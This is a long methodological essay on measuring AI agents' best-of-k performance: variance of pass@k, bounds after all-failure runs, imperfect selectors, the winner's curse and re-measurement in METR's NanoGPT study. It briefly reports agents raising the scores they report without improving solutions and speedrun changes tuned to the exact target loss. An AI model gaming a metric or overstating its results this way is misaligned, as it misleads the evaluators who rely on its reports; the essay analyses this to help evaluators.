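For pass-or-fail scores, the variance of the subset estimator has an exact formula. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive it from the overlap between groups of runs. Let $q = 1-p$ be the chance that a single run fails, and let $h_r$ be the chance that two randomly chosen groups of k runs have exactly r runs in common. Then

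$$h_r=\frac{\binom{n-k}{k-r}\binom{k}{r}}{\binom{n}{k}},\qquad \operatorname{Var}=\sum_{r=1}^{k}h_r\,\big(q^{2k-r}-q^{2k}\big)$$

Groups that share runs tend to fail together, and the term in brackets measures how strong this tendency is. With more runs, groups overlap less and the variance falls.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, a paper on evaluating language models during training, give a simpler approximation for large n:

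$$\operatorname{Var}\approx\frac{k^2(1-p)^{2(k-1)}\,p(1-p)}{n}$$

The next table applies both formulas to the agent with a one-in-five chance of success, whose true pass@5 is 0.67.

| Runs | Exact standard error of pass@5 | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The approximation is good with about 20 or more runs but too optimistic with five. Even with 20 runs, an estimate of 0.5 or 0.85 would not be surprising.

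Wang and colleagues recommend pass@k because they find it steadier than a score based on one answer per problem, but part of that steadiness comes from making more attempts. With the same n runs, pass@1 has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$, and their approximation multiplies this by $k^2(1-p)^{2(k-1)}$ for pass@k. For k = 5, this factor is below 1 only if the agent succeeds in more than about a third of its runs, so pass@5 is noisier than pass@1 on hard tasks, where retrying matters most.

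### When every run fails

If an agent fails all five of its runs, the subset estimate of pass@k is 0 for every k up to 5. The estimated standard error is also 0, because the variance formula uses the observed success rate in place of the unknown true one. Milletarì and Kundu warn that this doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. The bootstrap also gives a standard error of 0, because every resample contains only failures.

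The Clopper–Pearson method, published in 1934, gives a usable limit. It finds the success rates that are compatible with the observed count, using the exact binomial probabilities. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) states the lower limit for c successes in n runs, at error level a, as the a-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters c and n−c+1. Swapping successes and failures gives the upper limit. After n straight failures, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is

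$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

After five straight failures, the upper limit on the success rate is 45%. An agent with that success rate has a 95% chance of at least one success in five new runs, so the five failures are consistent with any pass@5 from 0 to 95%. In general, the upper limit on pass@k after n straight failures is $1-0.05^{k/n}$. For pass@5, the limit is still 53% after 20 straight failures and doesn't fall below 10% until 143.

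With five runs, a single success raises the estimated pass@5 from 0 to 1 but leaves it about as uncertain as before. The 90% Clopper–Pearson interval for the success rate is then 1% to 66%, which corresponds to a pass@5 between 5% and 99.5%.

Bayesian methods start from a prior distribution for the success rate and update it with the observed runs, so the estimated rate is never exactly zero. Milletarì and Kundu cite Hariri and colleagues (2026), who propose ranking models by such estimates instead of by pass@k. But with few runs, the result depends on the prior. After five failures, a prior that treats all success rates as equally likely gives an expected pass@5 of 0.45. The Jeffreys prior, another common default that puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1, gives 0.28. Evaluators who use either prior should state which one they used.

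Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested two methods that Mary Phuong and colleagues had proposed for estimating low success rates without hundreds of runs. One of them, the milestone method, splits a task into steps, estimates the agent's chance of passing each step when it starts from the end of the previous one, and multiplies these chances. If each of three steps has a 20% chance, the whole task has a 0.8% chance. An evaluator would need 125 full runs on average to see one success at the whole task, but only five attempts on average to see one success at a given step.

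Højmark and colleagues compared the milestone estimates with success rates measured over 100 full runs on each of ten tasks. The measured rate fell outside the confidence interval on only one task when a run had to pass every milestone in sequence to count as successful. It fell outside on seven tasks when any run with a correct final answer counted, and the milestone estimates were consistently too low. Agents can reach the answer by skipping milestones or passing them in a different order, and the method does not account for those routes.

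In the other method, an expert helps the agent by choosing among several proposed next steps, and the evaluator then lowers the estimated success rate to account for the help. (This method is called "expert best-of-N", but it is unrelated to best-of-k scores.) If the expert picks the i-th most likely proposal, the evaluator multiplies the estimate by $1/(i(i+1))$. The multiplier is one half even when the expert picks the most likely proposal, so ten such steps give an estimate of 0.1% for an agent that may need no help. The method underestimated the success rate on every task. Both methods reduce variance, but a low estimate from either is weak evidence that an agent can't do a task.

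### Averages over many tasks

A benchmark average can be precise even if the estimate for each task is not. Bjarnason and colleagues had ten runs on each of 500 software repairs. The standard error of pass@5 can be as high as 0.33 for one repair, but it is at most 0.015 for the average over all 500, because independent errors largely cancel. Research benchmarks rarely have so many tasks. If scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation on every task, the average best-of-3 over five tasks with three runs each has a standard error of about a third of that standard deviation.

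These figures describe uncertainty about the score on the benchmark's own tasks. A reader who wants to know how the agent does on similar tasks in general faces additional uncertainty, because a different selection of tasks would have given a different average. For M tasks chosen independently, Milletarì and Kundu write the variance of the average as

$$\operatorname{Var}=\frac{\tau^2+\overline{\sigma^2}}{M}$$

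where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true score between tasks and $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is the average variance of the estimate within a task. More runs reduce only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs each, the correct standard error of the average success rate was 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 0.025, about a third of that.

They applied this method to two versions of a Qwen model, before and after reinforcement learning, on about 500 business tasks. The trained version had a higher average success rate in all five business areas, by 4 to 15 percentage points. But for pass@5 and pass@20, the 95% confidence intervals for the overall difference included zero. This is partly because retrying helps the weaker version more, but it shows that a clear lead on single runs may not appear in pass@k.

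In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), which covered 14 code-writing systems on 99 problems, two or three runs per problem were enough to show where most of the uncertainty came from. With five runs instead of three, the interval for how much repeated running could achieve was a further 15% narrower.

### Can best-of-k be predicted for k above n?

More tasks can't make up for having fewer than k runs on each. If an agent tries thousands of tasks once and succeeds on half of them, its pass@2 could be 0.75 if it has an even chance on every task, or 0.5 if it always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest.

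Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove more generally that the numbers of successes in n runs per task determine only the averages across tasks of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ, where p is the success rate on a task. Pass@k depends on the average of every power up to pᵏ. When k is above n, many distributions of task difficulty therefore fit the data equally well but give different pass@k, apart from some special cases.

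They measured this gap using public data with 10,000 attempts at each of more than a hundred problems, for four combinations of model and benchmark. They asked what an evaluator with only 16 attempts per problem, but unlimited problems, could infer about the failure rate after 1,000 attempts. For the larger model on the MATH benchmark, the highest failure rate compatible with the data was about 2,600 times the lowest. For another combination, it was only 1.5 times the lowest. With 64 attempts per problem, the MATH ranges narrowed to about 3%.

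An evaluator can narrow the range by assuming a shape for the distribution of success rates. *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of predicting pass@k from small samples, on mathematics problems, programming contests and prompts that ask for harmful content. The predictions were checked against 10,000 attempts per problem.

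The most common method plots pass@k against k on logarithmic scales and extends a straight line. It predicted poorly and often gave success rates above 100%. The points all come from the same runs, so they are not independent, and a straight line may fit only at large k. A second method sorted the observed success rates into bins before fitting a distribution, and its predictions were too low at large k.

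Kazdan and colleagues instead assumed that success rates follow a beta distribution, with parameters α and β, and fitted it directly to the number of successes on each problem. The prediction is then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}$$

They also spent more attempts on the problems with the fewest successes. This combination gave the most accurate predictions on all three datasets, although the authors could not easily separate the effect of the fitted distribution from that of the extra attempts.

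The beta distribution doesn't always fit. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one model solved one problem in only 13 of 10,000 attempts but solved every other problem more than 20% of the time. A beta distribution can't represent one hard problem so far from the rest. Singh and Singh found that the fitted distribution understated the failure rate after 1,000 attempts by a factor of at least 85. The true failure rate was only about 0.2%, so the estimate of pass@1000 was off by only about 0.2 percentage points. The error matters more to someone who needs to know how many problems will remain unsolved.

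Singh and Singh also give limits that need no assumption about difficulty. They require only that the tasks are a random sample and that each has n runs. Let a and b be the ends of the Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of tasks with no success in n runs. Then for k above n,

$$1-b\;\le\;\text{pass@}k\;\le\;1-a^{k/n}$$

The lower limit holds because extra attempts can't reduce pass@k. The upper limit is the value if all tasks are equally difficult, which is when retrying helps most. Suppose an agent has five runs on each of 100 tasks and fails all five on 40 of them. Its estimated pass@5 is 0.60, but its pass@20 could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.99.

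For continuous scores, extrapolation depends on the shape of the upper tail, where data are scarcest. A normal distribution fitted to the five example runs gives a best-of-16 of about 1.1, while a log-normal, which has a longer upper tail, gives about 1.4. Five runs are too few to tell which fits better.

### How many runs to make

These results suggest the following minimum numbers of runs per task.

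| Purpose | Runs per task |
|---|---|
| Record the best of k runs, without predicting future ones | k |
| Average best-of-k over dozens of tasks | k, or preferably 2k |
| Estimate best-of-k on one task | 2k, or preferably 4k |
| Put a 95% upper limit on the median best-of-k for one task | 4.3k |
| Show that pass@k is below 10% on one task, if every run fails | about 28k |

The second and third rows are rules of thumb. With 2k runs, the top run still has half the weight in the estimate, and with 4k runs it has a quarter. A best-of-k figure for k larger than the number of runs, n, is a forecast, and it should come with the assumed distribution and the range that other distributions would allow.

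Evaluators who can't do more runs can choose a smaller k. Eight runs give a poor estimate of best-of-8, but if scores are normally distributed, they estimate best-of-2 almost as precisely as they estimate the mean.

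## Who picks the best run, and what is lost without a perfect judge?

Best-of-k assumes that someone can tell which of the k runs scored highest. The evaluator can, because they have the true score of every run. Choosing by the true score is called oracle selection. A user usually has to rely on a weaker selector, and so gets only part of the gain from the extra runs.

### What the selector can see

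On some tasks the agent can see its true score while it works. NatureBench asks agents to match or beat the main result of a recent paper from a Nature journal, and gives them a scoring service that they can query as often as they like. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, ran agents on 40 of these tasks and counted the best score reached at any point in an eight-hour run. Their own agent, Malena, beat the published result on 21.7% of the tasks with the GLM 5.2 model. Here the agent knows which of its solutions is best, so oracle selection is realistic. (Unlimited queries also let an agent tune its solution to the test cases, so the score may overstate how well the solution works on new data.)

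More often the agent sees only a proxy for the true score. MLE-bench consists of past competitions from Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests, and scores each solution on a hidden test set. The agent has to set aside some of its training data as a validation set and judge its solutions on that. *MARS* (2026), a paper on an agent for such tasks, writes the goal as finding the solution

$$s^*=\arg\max_{s} f(s, D_{\text{test}}, M)$$

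where $M$ is the competition's metric and $D_{\text{test}}$ the test data. Since the agent can't see $D_{\text{test}}$, it maximizes $f(s, D_{\text{val}}, M)$ on the validation data instead.

Other tasks have no automatic check. If five runs each produce a write-up explaining why a training method fails, someone has to read all five to find the best one. Majority voting, which picks the most common answer, doesn't help when every write-up is different. A model can act as the judge, but judges disagree even when they have detailed scoring rules, which research write-ups usually lack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, led a study that measured this disagreement, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). Two strong models graded the same answers on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations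 with scoring rules written by doctors, and their scores had a correlation of 0.78.

### How much of the gain survives

A simple model shows how the quality of the selector affects the result. Suppose the proxy score and the true score of a run are jointly normal with correlation r. The correlation is between runs by the same agent on the same task. Let μ and σ be the mean and SD of the true score. A run whose proxy score is z SDs above the proxy's mean then has an expected true score of $\mu + r\sigma z$. The highest of k proxy scores is on average $e_k$ SDs above the mean, where $e_k$ is the expected maximum of k standard normal values. The chosen run therefore has an expected true score of

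$$\mu + r\,\sigma\,e_k = \mu + r\,(\text{best-of-}k-\mu)$$

So for any k, the selector recovers a share r of an oracle's gain. The table shows the result for k = 8, where $e_8$ is 1.42. The third column uses the mean of 0.5 and SD of 0.35 from the five example runs, but with normally distributed scores.

| Correlation r | Gain over a single run, in SDs | Expected true score | Runs an oracle would need for the same gain |
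|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.00 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.60 | between 1 and 2 |

Extra runs are a poor substitute for a better selector. Matching an oracle that picks from eight runs takes about 70 runs at r = 0.6 and would take about a trillion at r = 0.2.

The correlation r between the proxy and the true score depends on the agent as well as the selector. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise with SD s, and true scores vary between runs with SD σ, then $r=\sigma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}$. When the noise is as large as the spread between runs, r is 0.71. An agent whose runs all score about the same has a low r even with a good validation set, but it also has little to gain from selection.

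### Choosing by validation score

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, measures how much it helps to pick runs by a development score. The agent can see this score, but a hidden grader determines the final result. For each of 14 models and 21 tasks, the paper takes eight attempts, picks the one with the highest development score, and compares its hidden score with those of a random attempt and the best attempt. Picking by development score gained 6.4 points over a random attempt (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 7.6), about half the gain from always picking the best attempt. The gain was positive on 20 of the 21 tasks, but the confidence interval for the individual task was entirely above zero on only 13.

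In the normal model, recovering half the gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. Yet the same development scores ranked the 14 models in almost the same order as the hidden scores, with a rank correlation of 0.96. A proxy can be good enough to compare models but mediocre at choosing between runs of one model, because averaging over many attempts removes most of the noise and selection has to rely on individual scores. Measuring how well a selector works therefore requires the correlation between development and hidden scores across runs on the same task.

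*OWE-Bench* also had the agents forecast their own scores. Picking the attempt with the highest forecast recovered 41% of the oracle's gain, compared with 50% when picking by development score from the same attempts.

Brilliantov and colleagues make a similar comparison on 29 MLE-bench tasks with GLM 5.2. In one setup, the agent makes independent runs of up to six hours each until it has used a total budget of 12 or 24 hours. The selected score comes from the run for which the agent reported the best validation score, and the oracle score comes from the run with the best test score. In another setup, Malena works in one continuous session and submits as many solutions as it likes. Scores are percentiles, the percentage of human competition entries that did worse.

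| Setup | Average of one six-hour run | Selected by validation score | Selected by test score (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs, 12 hours in total | 55.2 | 62.6 | 68.0 |
| Independent runs, 24 hours in total | 55.2 | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| One continuous session of 24 hours | – | 69.3 | 71.2 |

With independent runs, selecting by validation score recovered 58% of the oracle's gain at 12 hours and 57% at 24 hours. This fits the normal model, which predicts a constant share, but the confidence intervals are too wide for a strict test. The loss grew from 5.4 to 6.8 points because the oracle's gain grew. Brilliantov and colleagues point out that some of this loss is unavoidable, because the highest test score is partly luck that no selector could predict.

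The oracle scores for 24 hours of independent runs and a single 24-hour session are nearly equal, at 71.0 and 71.2. But the solution selected from the continuous session is 5.1 percentile points better on average (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.0), because selection is much better at identifying the best solution within one session. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that this is because a single session tests all its solutions on the same validation data. The agent chooses a validation set separately in each independent run, so scores from different runs aren't strictly comparable.

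They tried three fixes at the 12-hour budget. Starting every run from the same simple baseline and validation code cut the loss from 5.4 points to 2.0, but it also lowered the oracle score from 68.0 to 63.3 and the selected score from 62.6 to 61.2. Strict written guidelines on validation cut the loss to 3.8 points and raised the selected score to 63.7. A separate validation set hidden from the agent cut the loss to 4.5 points but lowered the selected score to 61.6, perhaps because it left less data for training. The intervals overlap, so none of these changes in the selected score is well established. The results do show why a small selection loss is a poor goal in itself, since an agent can achieve it by producing solutions that are all equally mediocre.

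Adding parallel agents can also raise the oracle score without much improving the result the user gets. In a 12-hour test on 14 tasks, running three sessions at once instead of one raised the oracle score from 63.2 to 70.4, but the selected score only from 58.8 to 59.8. The three sessions shared one machine, so the test added agents without adding hardware.

*AIRA_2* cites experiments by Edan Toledo and colleagues (2025) in which choosing the final MLE-bench solution by test score instead of validation score raised the share of competitions with a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. It gives two reasons for the gap. Agents may raise the score they report without improving the solution, and they use the same validation set both to improve their solutions and to choose between them. The longer an agent searches, the more its solutions fit the peculiarities of that set. Bugs can also inflate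 a validation score, and a harness may misread the score from the program's output.

### Any, first or last submission

The same problem arises within a single run when an agent can submit several times. McFadyen and colleagues let six models submit up to 999 answers per run on five benchmarks and counted a task as solved if any answer was correct, which is oracle selection among the submissions. In one condition the model received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was correct, and in the other it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved.

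Without feedback, a real user would have to decide which answer to use. McFadyen and colleagues therefore also scored these runs by their first submission and by their last. They report in a footnote, without giving numbers, that this lowered solve rates on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Solve rates did not drop on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, because models that found a correct solution kept it.

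Their results on repeated submission do give figures for the gap between the first answer and any answer. The table shows how many percentage points the solve rate rises when any correct submission counts instead of only the first. (HealthBench has continuous scores, so the study counted an answer as correct if it scored above the median.)

| Benchmark | No feedback | Told whether each answer is right |
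|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |

On SWE-Bench Pro, the gap without feedback is 12.7 points, so the footnote's claim of no drop must refer to the last submission. Models there improve on their first answer and keep the improvement, so a user loses nothing by taking the last answer, whereas on HealthBench the last answer is a bad choice.

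Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback most realistic where a user could get the same information by running code, checking a formal proof or using another reliable tool, and less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a companion post, says that extra computation seems to help most when agents can check their own work, and may help less when feedback is missing, delayed or noisy.

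### Can a model pick the best answer?

*Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper by Bradley Brown and colleagues that METR quotes, found that the share of problems solved by at least one sample kept rising as the number of samples grew by four orders of magnitude. But two automatic selectors, majority voting and reward models (models trained to rate answers), stopped improving after several hundred samples.

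More recent selectors do better in some settings. McFadyen and colleagues report that in a small pilot, a language model choosing between several answers recovered much of the gap on some benchmarks, but they give no figures for this either. The forecasts in *OWE-Bench* are stronger evidence because they come from 14 models and show that agents can recover about two-fifths of the oracle's gain by predicting their own scores. Both results involve far fewer samples than the hundreds at which the 2024 methods levelled off, so they don't show that newer selectors avoid that plateau. Both also concern tasks with a definite score, so neither measures how well a model can pick the best of eight research write-ups.

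### When more runs make the result worse

In the normal model, a selector with a positive correlation never does harm. But real proxies can fail at the top of their range, where the selected runs come from. For example, a program with a bug that leaks the validation answers into training may get the highest validation score and be useless on new data.

Suppose that 5% of an agent's runs contain such a bug. These runs always have the highest proxy score and a true score of 0. The other runs have a mean true score of 0.5 and an SD of 0.2, and the proxy has a correlation of 0.6 with their true scores. The chance that none of k runs has the bug is $0.95^k$, so the expected true score of the selected run is

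$$0.95^k\,(0.5+0.6\times0.2\,e_k)$$

With this selector, the result is 0.48 for one run and rises to 0.52 for three. It then falls to 0.45 for eight runs, which is worse than for one, and to 0.31 for 16. Oracle best-of-k keeps rising and reaches 0.78 at k = 8.

*The Little Scientist* (2026) found this pattern in a task on motif discovery, the search for short DNA patterns that certain proteins bind to. The agents' programs received a proxy score from a small test with 15 synthetic proteins and were later scored on a full benchmark with 53. Among 114 programs that the agents wrote in one attempt each, the two scores rose together up to a proxy score of about 0.87. Above that they no longer did, and the program with the highest proxy score did badly on the full benchmark.

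The paper then simulated selection by repeatedly drawing N programs from the pool and keeping the one with the best proxy score. The selected program's average score on the full benchmark fell as N grew, because larger draws were more likely to include the bad program. In a second pool of 83 programs without any such failures, the score rose with N and then levelled off. None of these programs had been repeatedly improved against the proxy, so selection alone was enough to lower the score. One bad program among 114 is little evidence of how common such failures are, but it shows that a single one can dominate the result.

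Pass-or-fail checks have the same weakness. Suppose that a verifier always accepts a correct solution but also accepts a wrong one with probability f, and that the agent tries again until the verifier accepts something. If the agent succeeds on a single try with probability p, the chance that the accepted solution is correct is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

With f = 0.05, this is 83% for an agent that succeeds one time in five, but only 17% for one that succeeds one time in a hundred, so the same false-positive rate limits retrying much more on hard tasks than on easy ones. The weaker agent has a pass@100 of 63%, but with this verifier its real success rate levels off at 17% however many times it tries.

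Across a set of tasks, extra tries can add wrong results without adding correct ones. Suppose an agent has a 0.5 chance per try of solving each of 50 tasks and can never solve another 50. With the same verifier and up to ten tries per task, it returns about 48 correct solutions and 22 wrong ones. With up to 50 tries, it returns the same number of correct solutions but 49 wrong ones. If a wrong result does more harm than no result, as it may when other researchers build on it, the user should stop much earlier.

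False positives in the benchmark's own grader inflate the published pass@k. Suppose the grader accepts a wrong answer with probability f. In the worst case, where errors are independent, a task that the agent never solves counts as solved after k tries with probability $1-(1-f)^k$. With f = 0.05, this is 40% at k = 10.

McFadyen and colleagues checked how often their grader, GPT-4o-mini, accepted wrong answers on Humanity's Last Exam. They had two stronger models regrade 2,374 submissions and used the verdicts on which both models agreed as the reference. GPT-4o-mini had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 0.05%. That rate would inflate the solve rate by at most 0.5 percentage points over ten tries and 4.9 over a hundred. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is a false-positive rate of 0.26%, which would allow 23 points over a hundred tries. The real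 inflation is probably well below these limits because the grader's errors were concentrated on a few questions. GPT-4o-mini had also rejected 22 of 184 correct answers, so its errors lowered scores more often than they raised them.

### Reporting the loss

Evaluators should report the single-run score, the selected best-of-k and the oracle best-of-k side by side, and explain how the selector works. For the 24-hour independent runs of Brilliantov and colleagues, these scores are 55.2, 64.2 and 71.0. The selected score is what a user would get. The oracle score is the highest that any selector could get by choosing one of the same runs. If users can see the true score of each run, the selected and oracle scores are equal, and evaluators should say so.

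Evaluators can estimate selected best-of-k without extra runs by adapting the subset estimator. They sort the n runs by proxy score instead of true score, give them the usual weights, and add up the weighted true scores:

$$\widehat{\text{selected best-of-}k}=\sum_{i=k}^{n} w_i\,y_{(i)}$$

Here $y_{(i)}$ is the true score of the run with the i-th lowest proxy score. As before, the estimate is unbiased because each weight is the share of groups in which the selector would pick that run. Suppose the five example runs, sorted from lowest to highest validation score, have true scores of 0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 1.1 and 0.4. For k = 3 the weights are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the estimate is 0.62. The mean is 0.50 and oracle best-of-3 is 0.85, so this selector recovers about a third of the oracle's gain over the mean. If runs tie on the proxy and the selector breaks ties at random, each tied run should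 get the average of the tied runs' weights.

This method requires a proxy score for each run that doesn't depend on the other runs. A model that compares several write-ups and picks the best one doesn't produce such a score, so the evaluator has to show it many groups of k runs and average the true scores of the runs it picks.

The budget should include the cost of selecting the best run. METR recommends counting all of an agent's costs, including the cost of running experiments, and notes that checking intermediate results can be expensive. Suppose a careful check of one run costs as much as the run itself and has a correlation of 0.6 with the true score. Eight checked runs then cost as much as 16 runs with a free validation score. If the validation score has a correlation of 0.5 with the true score, the normal model gives a gain of 0.85 SDs for the eight checked runs and 0.88 for the 16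 unchecked ones, so the extra runs help slightly more than the careful checks. For research write-ups, the cost of selection is mostly experts' reading time. If an expert takes an hour to judge each write-up, best-of-8 requires eight hours of expert time, even if the runs themselves cost almost nothing.

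## Does the winning score hold up when it is measured again?

The winning score usually drops when it is measured again. A measured score is a solution's true quality plus measurement error, and the solution with the highest measured score tends to be one whose error raised its score. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It inflates the reported score even when the selector has picked the right run.

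The name comes from auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win and pay too much. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) traces the name to a 1971 article by Capen and colleagues in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*, and notes that other fields have rediscovered the bias several times.

### Real variation and measurement noise

A run's true quality is the average score its final solution would get over many measurements. Suppose true quality varies between runs with an SD of 3 points, and each measurement adds normally distributed noise with an SD of 4. Measured scores then have an SD of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. The highest of eight measured scores is on average 1.42 SDs, or 7.1 points, above the mean. But only 9/25 of the variance in measured scores comes from true quality, so the winner's true quality is on average 2.6 points above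 the mean. The other 4.6 points come from measurement noise, so a second measurement of the winner would on average be lower by that amount.

If true quality has SD σ and the noise has SD s, the measured gain is $e_k\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}$. The correlation model gives the true gain, here for a selector with r = 0.6.

The 2.6 points are a real benefit of best-of-k. The solutions differ in quality from run to run, so someone who makes eight runs and keeps the winner gets a better solution than an average run produces. If all eight solutions were equally good, measurement noise would still put the highest score 5.7 points above the mean, but the user would gain nothing by choosing it.

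The subset estimator does not correct for this. It gives an unbiased estimate of the expected highest measured score, which here is 7.1 points above the mean.

Re-measuring a solution also differs from running the agent again. In the example, a new measurement of the winning solution averages 2.6 points above the mean, while a new run by the same agent averages zero points above it. A lower score on a second run therefore doesn't show that the first score was a measurement error.

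Noise can be large in the short training runs that research agents often use as tests. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) repeatedly trained a small language model for five minutes on a desktop computer, changing only the random starting weights. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.038 bits per byte. With that much noise, the best of eight runs of the same recipe would appear 0.054 bits per byte better than average. Longer training may be less noisy.

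### Hundreds of variants inside one run

The same inflation arises within a single run when an agent tests many variants of a program and keeps the fastest. Suppose an agent tries 650 variants, none of them faster than the original, and times each one once with a noise SD of 0.5%. The best variant will appear about 1.6% faster. If the agent averages eight timings of each variant, the false gain drops to about 0.55%. In both cases, noise alone will improve the best-so-far score about six times after the first variant.

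An agent can also accept harmful changes. If a change makes a program worse by one SD of the measurement noise, it will still look like an improvement in about 16% of tests. In those tests it looks better by half an SD on average.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measures how much the winning score overstates accuracy in loops where a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite that scores better on a fixed set of questions. In a study with hypotheses fixed in advance, when the loop selected on 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher. In earlier runs, only 4 to 39% of rewrites after the first round were real improvements.

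A lucky score may also block later progress, because every new candidate has to beat it. Hu and Tang's data fit this explanation but don't show that the loops missed real improvements because of it. Their loops edited short instructions, not research code. Hu and Tang expect the curse to be larger where the agent's own randomness adds noise to each candidate's score.

The effect also appeared in GEPA, a published program for optimizing instructions. On one question-classification task with 16 validation questions, GEPA's validation scores implied a gain of 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. So a score can be inflated even when the real improvement is large.

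### METR's NanoGPT study

The clearest test on a research task is METR's NanoGPT study, published in July 2026. Six models each got one long run, starting from the speedrun record of 85.56 seconds. Each run could spend up to \$10,000 over five days on model calls and computing, with access to 32 GPUs. The agents could time a solution as often as they liked, and were told to explore ideas with a few timings and confirm promising ones with eight.

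After the runs, METR re-ran every solution claimed as progress, plus the three best intermediate solutions for every \$500 spent, at least 40 times each. The raw curves for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had shown progress, but in these re-runs their final solutions were no faster than the baseline. The other four models kept some of their gains. METR also bases the expenditure horizon, its comparison between agents and paid human researchers, on these re-measured results.

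The table shows what happened to the gains of the two strongest models. The first row adds up the speedups that intermediate scores suggested for each model's main changes, and the last row multiplies the two rows above it.

| | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of estimated gains from the main changes | 1.85–2.05% | 1.6–1.7% |
| Gain after re-measurement | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Share of the speedup that the maintainer would merge | about 60% | about 50% |
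| Mergeable gain | about 0.9% | about 0.5% |

Some of the drop between the first two rows may come from overlapping changes, since two speedups don't always add up. The mergeable gains are roughly 0.8 and 0.4 seconds of training time.

The speedrun's maintainer, who decides which changes enter the official code, would accept about 70% of the agents' ideas. He liked GPT-5.5's faster data loader, which the agent developed after profiling its training logs. He rejected two changes that depended too closely on the exact target loss. One kept training until the loss reached the target, and the other froze part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of it. Re-measurement can't detect this problem, because the speedup recurs every time someone runs the same test. The maintainer's review instead assessed whether a change would be useful beyond that test.

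GPT-5.5 had produced about 650 variants, mostly small adjustments to a few settings. With that many, a variant could easily look fastest because of noise, which is why eight confirming timings were not always enough. Even with 40 timings per solution, luck has a small effect when the evaluator again keeps the best result. If 60 solutions are equally fast and a single timing has a noise SD of 0.5%, the best 40-run average will look about 0.18% too fast.

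Differences between machines can be as large as the gains. In one official speedrun submission, the contributor re-ran the previous record, listed at 86.10 seconds, and got 86.74. The new program took 86.22 seconds on the same hardware, which was 0.52 seconds faster than the re-run but slower than the listed time. The speedrun therefore credits the difference measured on the same hardware. Any re-measurement of a winner should include the baseline for the same reason.

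The study ran each model only once, so it can't show how much the surviving gains would vary between runs. It also predates several stronger models, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that the newest generation could change the results. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* has since covered 153 runs by 18 models on a different speedrun track. That track is for optimizers, the part of a training program that updates the model's weights. The best validated result, from Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap between the baseline and the human record, compared with 39.4% for Opus 4.8 and 8.1% for GPT-5.5. These percentages describe each model's best run and are not comparable with METR's.

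### Private variants on leaderboards

A developer can create the same bias by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. They found 27 private variants that Meta had tested before releasing Llama 4. (Several of the authors work at Cohere, which also enters models on the leaderboard.)

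To measure the effect of luck alone, researchers entered the same model in Chatbot Arena twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap was unremarkable. The researchers then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. This gap may reflect both noise and a real difference in quality. Publishing the better version is legitimate if users get that version, but Chatbot Arena did not guarantee that they would.

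The size of the advantage is uncertain. Singh and colleagues report in their main text that testing 20 variants raised the highest score by about 50 points in a simulation, but in their summary they report that 10 variants raised it by about 100. These figures can't both be right for the same simulation, since the highest score rises with the number of variants. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) resampled 4,676 Arena matches and estimated that choosing the best of 27 adds 32 to 56 points, depending on the evaluation setup. This is closer to the 50-point figure.

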